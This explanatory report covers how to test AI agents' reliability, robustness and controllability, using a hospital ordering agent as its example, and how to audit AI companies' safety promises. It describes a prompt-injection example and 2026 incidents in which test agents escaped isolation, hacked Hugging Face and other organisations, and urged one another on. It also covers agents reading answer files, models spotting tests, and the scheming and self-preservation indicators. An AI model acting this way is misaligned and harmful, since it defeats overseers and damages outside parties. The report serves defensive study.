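| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 6 |

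Which model ranks higher depends on the success rate a buyer needs. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the ranges overlap so much that either model could be ahead at both success rates.

The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain. METR (2026) analysed its own method and found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This is because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The true gap for this model may therefore be closer to fourfold than tenfold.

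The largest source of uncertainty in METR's measurements is the choice of tasks. METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, including the 50% figure for Mythos Preview. The 80% figures can also shift between versions of the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model on METR's older set of tasks, compared with 49 minutes in the table, although the 50% horizon hardly changed.

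An 80% success rate is still far too low for the hospital, which would receive one wrong order in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve that far isn't reliable either, because METR fitted it mostly to much lower success rates. For Opus 4.6, it would give a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds and a 99.9% horizon of less than half a second.

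### Robustness under changed conditions

Testers measure robustness by repeating the same tasks with one thing changed. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions to imitate hurried users, with typos, missing words and "pls". They also changed formats, for example by renaming data fields and turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". For each kind of change, they divided accuracy under that change by ordinary accuracy. Most models coped well with technical faults and new formats, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when the instructions were reworded.

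The good result for technical faults may be partly due to the test's design. The test software was meant to make 20% of the agent's calls to its tools fail. But in the code that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran as the code is written, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures. A hospital would need a harder test to find out how an agent copes when suppliers' websites are down for an afternoon.

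An average over different disturbances can hide a serious weakness to one of them. Suppose an agent gets 98% of orders right under each of 19 kinds of disturbance, but only 40% right under the twentieth, when a supplier lists prices per box instead of per item. Its average is 95%, even though it gets most of that supplier's orders wrong. Testers should therefore report each disturbance separately and judge the agent by the worst result. This takes many trials. Showing a failure rate below 1% under each of 20 disturbances takes 300 trials without a failure for each, or 6,000 in total. Testing all 190 pairs of disturbances in the same way would take another 57,000.

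Attackers look for the worst case on purpose, so random trials are little help against them. A dishonest supplier might hide a sentence in its product page that tells the agent to order 1,000 units, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent could process a million honest pages without a mistake and still obey the first dishonest one. (Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so a high robustness score there is no evidence of security.)

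An attacker may need only one success, so the right measure here is the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts, although it was the wrong measure for the hospital. If a hidden instruction works only 2% of the time, a supplier who tries it on 100 pages has an 87% chance of at least one success. Testers should therefore report how many attempts the attackers had, how skilled they were, and whether they could adapt after each failure. If two students find no successful attack in an afternoon, that is much weaker evidence than if professionals find none in a month. Once the developer has fixed the attacks that the testers found, repeating them only confirms the fixes, so the next test needs new attacks.

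### Maturity and the effect of an update

Evidence of maturity is a record of use that lists the version used, where and when it was used, how many tasks it performed and what went wrong. NASA's readiness scale summarises such a record as a single number, up to 9.

Engineers have adapted NASA's scale to machine learning. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) gives a system the level of its least mature part and requires a review before each move to the next level. A summary card records the state of the technology as it advances. The ten levels start at 0, which covers mathematical groundwork before there is any data. According to *RAIL* (2026), the adapted scale also has "switchbacks", which let a project return to an earlier level. A model may have to go back when its data or surroundings change, unlike a rocket valve, which suits NASA's scale because it stays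 proven once it has flown.

*RAIL* also describes a newer scale, based on interviews with defence experts who found the classic levels ineffective for AI. To advance on this scale, a system must meet thresholds for alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In its developers' case studies, commercial systems at level 9 on NASA's scale scored as low as 1 on the new one. A supplier's claim of "level 9" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which scale it refers to.

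A system is only as mature as its least mature part, so a model update can lower its maturity overnight. Suppose the hospital's agent has worked for two years, and the developer then replaces the underlying model. The database connection, the approval screen and the staff's training are as proven as before, but the system as a whole is less mature because the new model has never placed an order in this hospital. This can happen even when the new model is better. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

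The hospital can quickly recover some of the lost evidence by replaying old orders. Two years of orders come to about 146,000, and the hospital can run a large sample of them through the new version in simulation before using it for real orders. Staff should first check the orders on which the two versions disagree, because any change for the worse will appear there. A replay can't show how the new version deals with a supplier who answers differently, so staff still need to approve every order for a short period. The hospital should keep the old version ready to take over again until that period ends.

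### How measurement goes wrong

Test tasks are usually tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. This problem would show up in the hospital's data if the agent got one order in 1,000 wrong in testing but staff rejected one proposal in 100 during the eight-week trial. Testers should then compare the rejected proposals with the test cases, and will probably find a type of order that the test left out.

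Some benchmarks contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as incorrect answer keys. Without those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly and they looked less overconfident, because some had been marked wrong for confident, correct answers. Princeton also found that its agents had failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. The sign of such a fault is that every model, however capable, fails the same group of tasks.

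Errors can also inflate an agent's score. Princeton found that its agents could open a file containing the correct GAIA answers, and that some went straight to websites hosting the answers. The sign of this is a correct answer after very little work, so testers have to read the logs as well as the scores. How testers count cheating can also change a result greatly. According to Metavert, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

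Correlated trials cause a less visible error, because 3,000 orders may contain far less information than 3,000 independent ones. If they consist of 100 products ordered 30 times each, an agent that handles gloves correctly once will probably do so every time. Statisticians correct for this with an *effective* number of trials,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 orders are worth about 194, and a clean run supports a failure rate below about one in 65 instead of one in 1,000. In the data, correlation looks like GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, with groups that are all successes or all failures. After a clean run there are no failures to show a pattern, so the cautious choice is to count products instead of orders.

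Results also vary with how testers judge them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge. Rabanser and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge safety violations. People should check a sample of such verdicts by hand, as they would with a model that codes declarations.

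The hardest problem is that a model can recognise a test and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. The clues can be as trivial as a file path. Princeton's agents received attachments whose paths contained the benchmark's name, until the researchers removed it. A model might recognise a hospital test from a supplier called "Test Company A" or from 500 orders dated 1 January.

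Testers can run the same tasks with and without clues that reveal a test. If an agent follows the spending limit 99.9% of the time in an obvious test and 97% of the time in a realistic one, it is probably reacting to the clues, and only the lower figure is useful. Another sign is that the agent mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. Equal results are weaker evidence that the agent isn't reacting to clues, because it may be using one that nobody thought to remove. Random checks on real orders are the best protection, because the agent can't do well on them merely by spotting a test. They come too late to prevent the first mistake, so they should begin while the stakes are low.

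### Failures too rare to test for

Critics of testing argue that trials alone can't bound the failures that matter most. Most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a good average may hide the danger. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score for this reason. They also cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years of non-stop flying by a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

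The objection is correct about trials, but aviation engineers don't rely on trials alone. They also build a safety case that divides a rare disaster into several more common events, each of which they can test or rule out by design. The hospital could do this for its irreversible orders, such as made-to-measure implants:

- The agent proposes a wrong irreversible order less than once in 1,000 times, which takes 3,000 clean trials.
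- The manager misses fewer than one wrong proposal in 20, which takes about 60 planted errors, all of which she catches.
- No irreversible order reaches a supplier without her approval, because the agent's account has no permission to send one.

If the agent's errors and the manager's are independent, a wrong irreversible order will get through less than once in 20,000 times. Direct proof would take 60,000 clean orders, and at six a day that is 27 years. (The combined claim is a little less certain than its parts. Two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 90%.)

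The account's settings, which an engineer can read, are better evidence for the claim about permissions than the hospital's plan to have the agent attempt 100 unapproved orders. Even if all 100 attempts fail, the trials alone are compatible with a rate of 3%, or 66 unapproved orders a year. The attempts are useful for confirming that the settings work.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the argument. A manager easily spots an order for 10,000 hip implants but may well miss one for the left hip instead of the right, and a capable agent is more likely to make the second mistake. The planted errors should therefore resemble the agent's real ones. Someone also has to keep checking that the argument still describes the hospital. If the IT department widens the account's permissions during an outage and forgets to narrow them again, the calculation no longer applies, and the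 agent may work normally for months before anyone notices the change.

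## How to test whether people can control a system

A working stop button is only one part of controllability. The hospital's purchasing manager also has to notice that the ordering agent has gone wrong, and after stopping it she may have to cancel orders and run purchasing by hand. Testers learn more if they test each of the six functions of controllability separately: observe, correct, pause, stop, undo and take over.

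### A test for each function

The table gives one test per function for the hospital. No one should plan a test of their own work, and the staff on duty should not know when a test is coming.

| Function | What the testers do | Who runs the test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Plant faults, such as a doubled order, during ordinary shifts | Quality manager | An alert reaches the manager within 30 seconds, and she can name the affected orders |
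| Correct | Change a delivery address while the agent is working | Head of purchasing | Every later order uses the new address, and nothing else changes |
| Pause | Halt the agent in the middle of an order, then let it resume | Developer's engineer, with a hospital witness | Nothing goes out during the pause, and the agent neither skips nor repeats an order afterwards |
| Stop | Block the agent's account, then restart the agent | Head of IT | No order leaves more than 10 seconds after the command, even after the restart |
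| Undo | Cancel a batch of returnable orders | Quality manager, with the suppliers | Stock, budget and supplier records match those from before the batch |
| Take over | Have staff order by hand for a whole shift | Operations director | Wards get their supplies on time, and staff and agent never both order the same item |

Pausing and stopping need separate tests because they fail in different ways. An agent can lose its place in a task during a pause, and a stop command can lose its effect over time. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes intermediate steps. On IBM's "containment ladder", operators first limit how often an agent can use its tools, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases. A manager who is unsure will be more willing to slow the agent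 than to shut it down.

The companion report cites Google Cloud's suggestion to group an agent's actions so that people can undo them together. This would help if the agent had ordered an implant tray, matching screws and a delivery slot, since cancelling only one of the three would create a new problem for the hospital.

### Handing over control

ISO/IEC's controllability standard, TS 8200, defines a transfer of control as a change in who controls the system. One controller *disengages* by releasing a set of control points, and another *engages* by taking them over. A control point is any part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. The hospital agent's control points include its order queue, its budget limit and its account's permission to send orders.

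Transferring control of a system doesn't by itself change what the system does. The manager could hold every control point while the agent keeps placing orders, because she hasn't yet given it a command. A takeover drill therefore has to test both the handover and the first command after it.

Handovers can fail in two ways. If the agent releases the order queue before anyone has taken it over, nobody orders masks. If the manager starts ordering before the agent has released the queue, the wards get twice as many as they need. TS 8200 allows an engagement to include a confirmation, and the hospital should require one, along with a log that shows exactly one controller at every moment. It should also make each order an *atomic operation*, which either completes or doesn't happen at all, so that a handover can't leave an order half sent.

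Under TS 8200, an uncertain state counts as unsafe. So if the manager presses stop and the screen doesn't show whether the agent stopped, the system fails the test, even if the agent did stop.

Under the standard, a system that fails to carry out a command can return to its original state and then try again or stay there. That is sensible for most commands, but after a failed stop command, the system could go back to ordering. The hospital should instead specify that the account is blocked if a stop command fails.

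### The time condition

Control only prevents harm if people are fast enough:

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

t_detect is the time until someone notices the fault, t_decide is the time to choose a response, t_act is the time to carry it out, and t_harm is the time from the faulty action until it does damage.

Suppose a fault makes the hospital's agent take 20 actions a minute, each of them an order. An alert reaches the manager after 30 seconds, she needs four minutes to decide, and the stop takes 10 seconds. The total is 280 seconds, and in that time the agent sends

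20 × 280/60 ≈ 93 orders.

About 80 of the 93 orders go out while she is deciding. Only three go out while the stop takes effect, so a faster stop button would make almost no difference. Letting her pause the agent on suspicion and investigate afterwards would be better. If she pauses it 20 seconds after the alert, only 20 orders go out. If the ordering system enforced a cap of one order a minute, the original 93 would fall to fewer than five, and the cap would still allow seven times the normal daily volume.

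Whether 93 orders are too many depends on t_harm. If suppliers ship two hours after they receive an order, the manager has two hours to cancel it, and t_act includes the time she spends cancelling. At one minute per order, 93 cancellations take just over an hour and a half, which is fast enough. With the 15-minute delay from the earlier example, she would have 300 orders to cancel, and most would ship before she got to them.

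Irreversible orders need approval beforehand because their t_harm is practically zero. Approval also has a time limit. A patient may need the implant tomorrow morning, so the hospital should also test whether someone can approve an urgent order at night.

Testers should measure all three times in unannounced drills and judge the hospital by its slowest drill, because an average can hide a single long delay, such as the one on the night when the manager was in the lift. Even after 20 drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be about one in seven, by the same calculation as for wrong orders.

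### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several organisations found that agents under test had reached computers outside the tests. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks in July, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an internal research model got onto the internet, entered an application on the cloud platform Modal on 9 July, and broke into Hugging Face's servers starting on 11 July.

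METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

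The isolation safeguard failed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Detection then took so long that even an instant response would have come a week too late. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, ten days after the first outside intrusion and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. The company began stopping the tests that day.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, so they repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. A hospital can test for this weakness by giving a warning to a clerk on the night shift and timing how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop its AI agent.

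In OpenAI's account, some agents obeyed one another. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. TS 8200 requires a controller to be authorised, so testers should also send commands from an unauthorised source, such as a supplier's chatbot, and check that the agent ignores them.

The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The hospital could test for this by asking its agent for an item that no approved supplier has in stock. The agent passes if it reports that it can't fill the order, and fails if it looks for an unapproved supplier.

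OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, tighter limits on access to the internet and model weights, stricter alignment requirements, and more computing power for monitoring what models write as they reason. It also commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited this review to 7–13 July. OpenAI therefore did not ask the reviewers to examine the missed warning in May or the alarm on 19 July, which matter most for judging whether its staff could control the agents.

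In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in tests going back to April. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests, so the barrier around the test was at fault here too.

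Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's public disclosure. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, which also reports that AISI identified no real-world harm.

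AISI had left internet access on and switched off some of the models' normal safety controls, so little besides the task's instructions kept the agents within bounds. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is commercially available in the form AISI tested, and that the institute asked for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident. The ten runs in 122 therefore do not measure how often commercial products fail. But they show that an instruction to stay within bounds is a weak control, and the hospital is right to rely on its agent's permissions instead.

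AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which compares well with OpenAI. But that hour includes only the time taken to decide and act. To judge the institute by the time condition, we would also need to know how long the agents had been active before anyone noticed.

### Whether human oversight is real

Critics argue that human oversight is often nominal because the person with the authority to intervene has too many decisions to check or trusts the machine too much to question it.

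Experiments support the concern that people trust automated systems too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%.

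This casts doubt on the hospital's safety argument for irreversible orders, which depends on the manager missing fewer than one wrong proposal in 20. If she caught only 45% of them, about one order in 1,800 would be wrong and still get through, instead of one in 20,000. At six irreversible orders a day, that is more than one wrong order a year instead of one every nine years. Purchasing isn't radiology, and 27 people are a small sample, but the hospital shouldn't assume that its manager will do much better until she has caught the planted errors.

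The evidence on overload is less rigorous. The Singapore Consensus companion report cites submissions to the American government in which Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, identify "approval fatigue", the habit of approving without reading, as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose. For example, a dishonest supplier could trigger 50 harmless approval requests so that the manager approves a harmful 51st without reading it.

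Defenders of human oversight reply that it works if someone plans which cases people review, what information they get and how much time they have. Singapore's framework for agents restricts review to four kinds of case: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. At the hospital, people would review the six irreversible orders a day and a few unusual ones.

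How she gets her information also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions. People followed wrong suggestions less often when the design forced them to think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the suggestion, than when they only received an explanation with it. The manager could read the surgeon's request and enter the implant's size and side before she sees the agent's order. She will probably dislike this, since participants rated the most effective designs worst.

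In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. This supports making a named person responsible for approvals.

Anthropic's data on real use are more ambiguous. According to the companion report, experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agents more often. They may have learned when to step in, but the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Users who approve fewer actions beforehand will also have more mistakes to interrupt.

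The critics are right that a person with a button is not adequate oversight. The defenders have shown that better design reduces this problem, but not that it eliminates it, and no design will let one person check 20 orders a minute. A declaration's promise of "human oversight" should therefore carry little weight until the signatory can show how many planted errors its overseers catch.

### Models that nobody can recall

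A hospital that runs its agent on its own copy of an open-weight model can pass all six tests, but the developer can't recall the model. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to install it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the model and 900 update within a month. The other 100 still have the fault, and the developer may not know which ones they are.

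The Singapore Consensus explains that users can also easily disable an open model's external safeguards, such as content filters. It estimates that open models are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a capability that a developer can shut off today may be on thousands of private computers within a year.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at AISI. NIST (2026) reported that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders and included a deliberate route for the attacker, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. But an attacker with a private copy can keep trying, and no company can close his account. At that success rate, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of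 at least one success.

Defenders of open models answer that closed ones concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure, since every customer loses their agent if the developer goes bankrupt. Open weights also let independent researchers look for faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges these benefits and notes that some models would be dangerous whether open or closed.

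These are good reasons to publish most models, but they don't solve the problem of recall. When more researchers can study a model, they may find a fault sooner, but nobody can then remove it from every copy. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A fault in a translation model is a nuisance, but a model that helps people make biological weapons would be a permanent danger.

Developers can't recall a model after releasing its weights, but they can partly make up for this by building safety into the weights. In one study cited in the Singapore Consensus, removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as a model protected only by methods applied after training. Researchers don't yet know which other capabilities this works for. Methods that try to make a trained model forget material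 have withstood only a few hundred steps of deliberate retraining. Developers should therefore test an open model in the most dangerous form a user could give it. The Consensus describes such testing as uncommon.

### Unsolved problems in control

Researchers from 13 countries discussed the Singapore Consensus in May 2026, and it came out in July. Its chapter on control lists several problems that affect the observe function. Companies use automatic monitors to check a model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. These monitors miss things, and an attacker can fool them. If a developer rewards a model for satisfying the monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from it.

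OpenAI is investing more in monitoring models' written reasoning after the July incident, but that reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer. In some experiments, models chose an answer because of a hint they shouldn't have used, then gave a logical argument for it, so a monitor that read only the argument would find nothing wrong.

It is also unclear who can check a system more capable than its overseers. Researchers have tried having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and having weaker but more trusted systems watch stronger ones. These methods might not work for systems far beyond human ability, and nobody has verified that the AI overseers have the right goals. AI companies already face this problem because they increasingly use AI to supervise AI inside their own laboratories, and the people in charge may be unable to tell whether the supervision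 works.

One proposal is to block an agent's next action if a separate AI system, which can't act by itself, estimates that the action would break a safety rule. Another is to build hardware that can prove who is running which model, so that one country could check another's promises without seeing its secrets. Both still need a lot of engineering.

The Consensus also warns against "safetywashing", or presenting research as safety work when it has no net safety benefit. Better methods of overseeing powerful systems could encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. This concern seems justified, because a company that trusts its monitors will probably give its agents more freedom.

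The companion report also has a large gap. Its controls are for malfunctioning, compromised or misused agents. They don't address an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and pursues the wrong goal effectively. The six tests would catch such an agent only if it resisted one of them, and it might not resist if it recognised that it was being tested.

### Warning signs

Since tests can miss a problem, someone also has to watch the system in use. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They distinguish *indicators*, which are behaviours that could signal a coming loss of control, from *indications*, which are documented cases of that behaviour. They propose seven indicators:

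- *Scheming*: pursuing the wrong goals covertly while appearing to cooperate
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users, or the people who operate the system
- *Deception*: systematically creating false beliefs, including by leaving things out
- *Self-preserving behaviour*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what the system may have
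- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- *Model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing good behaviour over time in use

The hospital can watch for some of these problems with data it already has. If the agent tries to use a permission it lacks, the attempt will appear in the ordering system's log, and a slow rise in the share of proposals the manager rejects would suggest drift. Scheming is much harder to spot, because a successful schemer's record looks like a good agent's.

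Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrections don't work.

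The July incidents don't fit this scale well. OpenAI's agents were in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they acquired resources without authorisation and did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. The scale, published in February, seems to be designed for tests whose effects stay within the test. It would work better if the level depended on where the effects occur.

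An organisation that adopts the indicators also has to decide in advance how it will respond to each one. At the hospital, if the agent tries even once to use a permission it lacks, the manager could be required to approve every order until an engineer finds out why.

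## How to check whether a promise has been kept

A hospital can test its own ordering agent at any time, but someone outside an AI company usually can't run such tests and has to judge the company's promises by what it publishes. An auditor should therefore work out what a promise requires before reading the company's documents, because one who reads them first will tend to interpret the promise in a way that fits those documents.

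### An auditor's order of work

The auditor first records the exact words of the promise, who made it and when, and saves a copy, because companies revise these texts. For example, the answer to whether Anthropic had an unconditional pledge to pause dangerous development changed between January and March 2026.

Before looking at the company's record, a reviewer lists the evidence that would show it kept the promise and the evidence that would show a breach. The reviewer also separates published policy from practice, since a rule that requires tests doesn't show that anyone ran them. The table shows this for four promises from earlier sections.

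| Promise | Published policy | Evidence of practice | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | The framework | The same document, with its date | No framework on the company's website on that day |
| Attack-test models before release (Chinese industry commitments, 2024) | A statement that the company does this | A dated report that names the version tested | A release date earlier than the tests |
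| Hold back a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds (Seoul) | The thresholds and a rule for decisions | Test results and the minutes of the decision | Release of a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Let people promptly take over a system (Chinese draft pledge, 2019) | A procedure and a time limit | Logs of unannounced drills | A drill in which nobody could take over in time |

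Anyone can check the first promise on a website. Checking the other three requires records that usually only the company has, so most published checks cover only the policy.

The auditor then has to choose how to score. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three methods. An auditor can grade each commitment as written, turn the commitments into specific controls and check those, or assess how mature the company's processes are. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the first method, one auditor might give the company a B and another a D. Under the second, an auditor could check whether the list of people with access matches the list of people who need it, and whether someone reviews the access list every month. Controls leave less room for interpretation,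 but the company often designs them itself, so the auditor should check that they cover the whole promise before checking whether the company follows them.

Finally, she sends her draft to the company, sets a deadline for a reply, and publishes the reply next to the score. The company may point to a test report she missed. But its reply is one more statement by the company, so she should change a score only if a document supports the change.

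### What published checks have found

The Seoul promise to publish a framework had a deadline, which made it easy to check. By late 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had none in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

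The other 12 companies published frameworks, but these commit them to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%. They warn that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

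Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against eight commitments that the White House obtained from them in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models by attacking them. A company earned a point only if material it had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

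Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The paper calls this substantial agreement. But about half of the final scores were points, so the two would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.51. The whole group settled the disagreements and published a reason for every score, so readers can check them. A gap of one or two indicators (3.3 percentage points each) between companies means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be due to chance differences in scoring.

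Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and other ways to trace the origin of images and sound. Companies that make no image or audio models received all four points by default, as many as Apple earned in total.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The 22.9% figure can't be right, because even if the other five had all matched the best score of 66.7%, the average would be under 21%.

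The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, with 37 indicators for nine companies, but relies more on the graders' judgement. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. One of them, Yi Zeng, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

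The lowest grades are for existential safety, which includes controls on the models that companies use internally. No company scored above a D+ in it. DeepSeek also received an F for risk assessment, although it had signed the Chinese industry commitments, which include attack-testing before release. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess, so the F reflects how little DeepSeek publishes. The company may still have run the tests.

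The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody else can calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. It also has a stake in two of the indicators. Companies score higher on one for answering the institute's survey, and on the other for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against developing superintelligence. Both indicators belong to a domain with ten, so they can't explain the large gaps in the ranking.

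OpenAI could get both 83.3% and a C because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing what it promised, while the institute's reviewers judged how good its practices were. Those practices can be inadequate even if the company does everything it promised.

### Disclosure is easier to score than safety

All these checks depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues point out that a score of zero may mean only that a company published nothing, and that companies had promised to publish evidence for just one of the eight commitments.

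A company can therefore raise its score without becoming any safer. Only Anthropic earned the point for a programme against insider threats, because only Anthropic had indicated publicly that it had one. A competitor that has run such a programme in secret for years would earn the same point by publishing a paragraph about it on its website. But the competitor may have a good reason to keep quiet, since describing its defences could help a thief.

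A company can get a lower grade for disclosing a practice than for keeping quiet about it. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers held the delay against OpenAI, though no other company disclosed how its external tests and internal use were related.

The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely for the breadth of its tests and its work with external testers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's own tests. The reviewers may have been right about the breadth of the tests, but the published evidence didn't show them that the barrier around the tests was weak.

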